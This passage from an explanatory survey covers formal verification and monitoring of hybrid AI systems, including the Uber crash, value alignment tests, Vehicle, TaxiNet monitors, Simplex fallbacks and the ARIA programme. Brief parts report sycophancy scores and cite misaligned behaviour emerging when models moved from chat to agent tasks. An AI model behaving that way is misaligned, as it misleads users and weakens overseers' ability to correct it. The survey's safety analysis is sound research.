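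| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Much of the drop in map-reduce scores seems to come from the interface. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting them up usually removed the answer options. The model copies working on the parts answered open questions, and the final step had to match their answers to options the copies had never seen. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean the models had become less careful.

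Averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8. A developer who tested one model in a harness would learn little about how another would behave in it.

The two studies' findings are compatible. Safety behaviour mostly survived when the harness kept the whole question and asked for an answer in words, and it often failed when the model could act instead. Neither study tested a full planner with consequential tools. Gringras's ReAct agents had only harmless tools and used them in about a quarter of cases, while Gupta and colleagues' models chose their tool calls without a planner. However, Gringras cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training based on human feedback failed to prevent misaligned behaviour when a model moved from chat to agent tasks.

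### The 2018 Uber crash

A fatal car crash shows how interfaces can fail outside the laboratory. The car had no preference learner, so the case is evidence only about interfaces.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to Just Auto's account of the preliminary findings, the software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle.

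IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each time Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian, it treated her as a new object and lost the record of her earlier movements. It therefore couldn't work out that she was moving into the car's path. While it classified her as unknown, it assumed she was standing still.

A classifier should revise its label as it gets better images, and predicting a path from past positions is a sensible way to track someone. But the tracking relied on the label staying the same, and the classifier didn't guarantee that. Giving the object an identity number that didn't change with its label would have preserved its history of positions.

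About a second before the impact, the software determined that a collision was unavoidable. Braking could still have made it less severe, but a feature called action suppression held the brakes back. Uber's engineers had added it to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The Volvo's own automatic braking was also off because its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors, so the combined system lacked a safety feature that the ordinary car had.

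Uber relied on the human operator to brake in an emergency, but the system wasn't designed to alert her. Holding back the brakes was acceptable only if she was watching the road. The Nation Thailand reported that the NTSB named the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road because she was visually distracted.

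## What has been verified about hybrids, and how

Investigators found the faults in Uber's interfaces after a person died. Researchers use formal verification to look for such faults earlier, by proving that a system has a stated property or producing a case in which the property fails. They have applied it to learned values, to programs that call a neural network, and to controllers that rely on a camera.

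### Testing a robot's values with a few questions

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a "driver's test" for values, a short set of questions that separates aligned robots from misaligned ones. They call a policy $\pi'$ $\varepsilon$-value-aligned in an environment if, from every state $s$,

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $R$ is the person's reward function, $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from $s$, and $V^{\pi'}_R(s)$ is the expected total reward of the robot's policy from $s$. Alignment is exact when $\varepsilon = 0$.

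This definition is about behaviour, but the test examines the robot's reward function. Two assumptions connect them. The robot must be rational, meaning it takes only actions that are best under its own reward function. Both its reward function and the person's must also be weighted sums of the same known features.

Suppose the mug robot has two features, the number of movements over the keyboard and the number of other movements. The owner's weights are −50 and −1. The shortcut takes one movement over the keyboard and four others, so it is worth −54 to the owner. The detour takes ten ordinary movements and is worth −10. If the robot has weights $w_k$ and $w_o$ and says that it prefers the detour, then

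$$10w_o > w_k + 4w_o, \quad\text{so}\quad w_k < 6w_o.$$

If the robot also prefers a ten-movement detour to a twelve-movement one, $w_o$ must be negative. When these three routes are the only options, any rational robot that answers both questions correctly will take the short detour, whatever its exact weights.

The general test does the same for every state. It compares each action $a$ that is best for the person with each worse action $b$, and requires the robot's weights $w'$ to satisfy

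$$w' \cdot (\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)) > 0,$$

where $\Phi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes $a$ and then follows the person's best policy. Most of these inequalities are usually redundant, and the tester can drop them. In a small grid world with a goal, dry ground and water, two questions were enough to verify any rational robot. The inequality has to be strict, because a robot whose weights are all zero would pass a test of "at least as good" and could then do anything. Passing the test proves alignment, but the condition is stricter than necessary, so an aligned robot can fail.

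The guarantee weakens if the robot is a black box and the tester can only see which action it takes in chosen states. Exact verification is impossible in this case because a policy may act partly at random, so a correct action today doesn't rule out a wrong one in the same state tomorrow. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the states. The most accurate, adapted from a method for teaching robots by example, was nearly perfect in random grid worlds. Another needed fewer test states but passed more misaligned robots.

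Most people can't write down their reward function, but a program can learn it from their comparisons and use it to build the test. In a driving simulation, with a second program standing in for the person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them used only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72 per cent accurate.

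### What a verified reward function says about the planner

Verifying a reward function guarantees very little if the planner doesn't always find the best plan, because the test checks only which plan the robot ranks first, not by how much. Suppose the mug robot's weights are −7 and −1. It passes both questions, since −7 is below −6. But it scores the shortcut at −11 and the detour at −10, so a planner that can fall one point short of the best score may take the shortcut, and the owner would lose 44 points.

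A designer could demand a margin larger than the planner's worst error, but would have to know that error, which can be large even when the reward function is perfect. In Bakshi and Bose's hopper experiment, hard search did harm even though it used the true reward function, which would have passed any test of this kind.

The feature totals $\Phi$ also depend on how the environment responds to actions, so the result covers only the environment used to compute them. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built test environments can verify a robot for every environment with the same states and reward function. However, the tester must be able to build any environment and read the robot's entire policy in each one. The robot must still be rational, so the method doesn't help with a planner that makes mistakes.

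### Joining a proof about a network to a proof about a program

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, consider programs in which ordinary code calls a neural network. They split the proof that such a program is safe into three claims:

1. The program is safe if the network's answers have some property $\Phi$, stated in ordinary units such as metres. (This $\Phi$ is unrelated to the feature totals above.)
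2. The answers have property $\Phi$ if the network itself has a property $\Xi$, stated in the rescaled numbers that it works with.
3. The trained network has property $\Xi$.

Interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks every step, suit the first claim. They work poorly on networks, and the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had a few hundred neurons. Specialised solvers suit the third claim and can handle networks with up to millions of neurons. Neither kind of tool suits the second claim, and Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the embedding gap. Developers typically write the property separately for each tool and judge informally whether the versions agree.

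Vehicle is a language and compiler that lets them write it once. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a car that drives along a straight road, 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. A small network $f$ receives the current sensor reading $x$ and the previous one $y$, both measured from the centre of the road, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The property it needs is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

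$$|f(x, y) + 2x - y| < 1.25.$$

To see why this is enough, let $d$ be the amount by which the network's output differs from $y - 2x$. Substituting into the equations for the car's motion makes the earlier positions and velocities cancel, which leaves

$$\text{next position} = d + g - 2e + e',$$

where $g$ is the latest change in wind speed, $e$ is the current sensor error and $e'$ is the previous one. The car is therefore always less than $1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3$ metres from the centre, which is exactly where the road ends.

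Daggitt and colleagues proved the first claim in Agda, an interactive theorem prover. Vehicle then translated the property into the network's scale, on which 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and produced two queries for Marabou, a solver. For each query, Marabou searches for an input on which the network violates the property. If no such input exists for either query, the network satisfies the property for every allowed input, not just for a sample. Vehicle passes this result back to Agda, which completes the proof.

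They believe this is the first modular proof of a complete program of this kind to use both sorts of prover, and they call the example "a toy scenario". Agda accepts Vehicle's result without checking it. The proof assumes the network's arithmetic is exact, but real networks round their numbers. Marabou can handle only linear constraints. The method needs a clear specification, which rules out most vision and language tasks.

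A designer could use the same approach on part of a preference learner. If the distance to the laptop is one of the reward model's inputs, a solver might prove that the score never rises as the mug gets closer. With such a proof, a planner couldn't exploit that kind of error, but the proof wouldn't show that the owner agrees with the rule.

### Learned perception on an airport taxiway

When a network's input is a camera image, engineers have no formal description of which images show, say, a plane drifting to the right. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed using assume-guarantee reasoning for such systems, so that engineers can verify the other components separately. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues do this by leaving the network out of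 the proof and computing which of its mistakes the other components can tolerate.

Their example is an experimental system that keeps a plane near the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading from a photograph, and a controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the simplest version, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide both the position and the heading into three ranges. The computation has three steps:

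1. Find every way in which the controller and the plane can break a rule, allowing the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong.
2. Work backwards to find the estimates after which the system can no longer guarantee safety.
3. Remove those estimates. The sequences that remain form the weakest assumption.

"Weakest" means that the assumption rules out every network that can make the plane unsafe, and no others.

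The assumption allows the network to give some wrong answers. For example, if the plane is far to the right and heading further right, the network is allowed to report that the plane is in the centre and heading right, or far to the right and heading straight, because the controller turns left in either case, as it would for the correct answer. The assumption therefore gives the network's developers a more relevant target than overall accuracy.

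Nobody can prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption for every possible photograph, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a monitor that would check the network's estimates against it while the plane is moving. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so it needs a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to estimates, and for some systems no such version exists.

The simplest monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the modelled plane can safely reach. In the model, each command has only one result, so the monitor can compute where the plane is from the starting position and the commands, without relying on the camera being right. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the network, but it depends heavily on the model of the plane. A gust of wind or a slippery surface could move a real plane without changing the monitor's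 state.

The computation scales well for a system of this kind. With 101 position ranges, the model of the plane and controller had 92,709 states, and a laptop produced a 301-state assumption in 82 seconds.

To estimate how often the monitor would intervene, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images. In their model, the monitored plane never broke either rule. But the probability that the network has broken the assumption approaches 1 as the plane keeps taxiing, and a more accurate network only delays this. The plane therefore needs a safe fallback for when the monitor rejects an estimate.

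### Handing over to a verified fallback

In the Simplex design, a monitor responds by switching control from the unverified controller to a simpler, verified fallback. Zheng and colleagues recommend a version of this design for vehicles and drones.

The monitor has to hand over while the fallback can still prevent an accident. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle and the fallback can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes

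$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}.$$

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore hand over at any check where less than 42 metres remain, because waiting for the next check would leave less than 40. The threshold must be slightly higher if the unverified controller could speed up between checks.

The proof must show that the fallback keeps the system safe starting from any state in some set, and that the unverified controller cannot take the system out of that set between checks. Neither condition depends on how the unverified controller works, so the guarantee carries over to a hybrid with any preference learner and any planner, as it does with a shield.

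A Simplex monitor needs only one safe fallback, so it is usually easier to verify than a full shield, but it can be more restrictive. If the fallback can only brake, the monitor will switch to it even when steering around an obstacle would have been safe.

In the Uber crash, the software concluded that the car would crash only when it was too late for a handover to prevent it. The Volvo's own braking system, which could have served as an independent fallback, was off.

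The fallback also has no access to what the preference learner has learned. If the owner has told the car never to stop on a level crossing, an emergency stop may still leave it there unless an engineer has also put that rule into the fallback. The more often the monitor intervenes, the less the system's behaviour reflects the owner's preferences.

### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

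*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a general form that such guarantees could take. The system needs a world model, which describes how actions affect the environment, a safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, as long as the world behaves as the model allows. The model can leave out irrelevant details, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, it should allow for too many outcomes rather than too few, so that it includes what really happens. The model behind the hot-water tank's shield does this by giving a range for the inflow instead of an exact figure.

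The definition also allows a probability distribution over specifications, so a preference learner's posterior could serve as the specification. The guarantee would then be only as accurate as the posterior.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds's *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people identify the threats that concern them and address those directly. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have understood the practical limits of verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats.

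This objection is weaker for simple machines, since an engineer can measure how fast a tank fills, but it is much harder to answer when the world model has to include people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and others, asks how anyone could write a model of human psychology that covers everything a person might do.

One such model is easy to write because it allows the person to do anything at any time. But a planner that used it could not treat a stop command as evidence that its action is bad, so it would lose its reason to ask. To preserve deference, the model has to rule out some behaviour, such as stopping good actions most of the time, and the guarantee then fails for anyone who behaves that way. A fixed stop rule avoids this problem because a proof about it needs no assumption about why people press the button.

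### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this approach since mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

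The programme has since changed course. It had expected to develop specialised AI to work with its tools, but ARIA stopped selecting a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explains that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain the same abilities. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The £18 million intended for machine learning went to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs.

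ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

For hybrids, the soonest benefit is likely to be in the conventional code around the learned parts, such as rule modules, monitors and permission systems. Ammann cites the HACMS programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, as an encouraging precedent. It put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers. Such proofs have historically required much more effort as systems grow, and ARIA hopes AI can reduce that effort.

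Certifying a whole physical system, including its main controller, run-time monitor and backup controller, remains a longer-term goal. The thesis also covers how to elicit people's preferences about risk and combine them fairly, but as a social and institutional question that comes before verification. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists an active theory project led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, who worked on Vehicle. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

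### World models that the agent learns

Nobody can write a complete model of a busy warehouse in advance. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an agent should learn a world model that a verifier can analyse, along with a measure of how far to trust that model in each situation.

In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a promising shortcut. Its learned model predicts the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. Delgrange also suggests a rule that the robot adopt a new policy only if it beats the old one in every world model that fits the data. This rule has worked with small sets of states and fixed data, but it needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale.

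Delgrange's proposal is a research agenda without experimental results. Its reward function comes from a formal specification, so as described it has no preference learner. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of a model's error tend to assume that the data stay the same, while a robot's data change when its policy changes.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't make a world model safe. Errors in observations, memory, predicted dynamics, plan evaluation, execution or later updates can lead to unsafe decisions. Held-out accuracy was also a poor guide to the reward models that Bakshi and Bose tested.

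### Computational limits

Even with a perfect world model and specification, checking a system can take too long. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* collects several results on this. Verifying simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so as far as anyone knows, the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size. For one simplified kind of transformer, the design behind most language models, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory needed can grow exponentially. A finite number of tests also can't generally certify behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs.

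These are worst-case results, as the paper says, and particular systems can be much easier to verify. The queries about the car controller belong to an NP-complete class of problems, but the network was small enough for Marabou to answer them.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no method for verifying highly general AI can be sound, complete and tractable. A sound method never approves an unsafe system, a complete one never rejects a safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time.

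For many hybrids, completeness is easier to give up than soundness or speed. A verifier that rejects any plan it can't prove safe within a second is sound and fast, and the owner loses only some good plans. This works best when the robot can safely do nothing while it looks for another plan. A car on a motorway can't, so it would also need a fallback.

Gumbau Mezquita's other main result is that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next modification. The proof uses Rice's theorem. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing in any way that affects their behaviour.

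This matters for preference learners because their scores change whenever they receive new answers, so a proof about the scores may no longer hold after the next comparison. But the conclusion is too pessimistic for hybrids in which only one part changes. Engineers can verify the learned part again after each update and keep the old version if the check fails. Vehicle supports this by storing a digital fingerprint of the network, so the Agda proof stops working if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. Engineers can also prove properties that don't depend on the learned part, as they do with shields and Simplex fallbacks.

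### How much of a hybrid the proofs cover

A shield or a Simplex fallback can protect a hybrid of a preference learner, a planner and rules, but only against harms an engineer has described. None of the proofs compared below shows that such a hybrid will do what its owner wants or keep its incentive to accept correction. The test of values comes closest, but it assumes a perfect planner.

| Method | Property | Main assumptions | Largest system handled |
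| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value alignment test | Every policy that is best for the robot is also best for the person | Rational robot, shared features, known environment | Proofs checked in grid worlds; approximate tests in a driving simulation |
| Vehicle | The car never leaves the road | Limits on wind changes and sensor error, exact arithmetic | Three-layer network with two inputs |
| Assumptions about perception | The plane stays on the taxiway and within 35 degrees of the centre line's direction | Accurate model of the plane, safe response when the monitor intervenes | 92,709-state model with 303 possible network outputs |
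| Simplex | The system never enters a forbidden state | Verified fallback, reliable monitor, early enough handover | Any learned controller, but the fallback must be simple enough to verify |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | A quantitative safety specification holds | World model that covers every relevant effect, correct specification | General framework, with no single system to measure |
| Verifiable learned world models | A formal specification holds as the agent learns | Reliable estimates of the model's own error | Research proposal |
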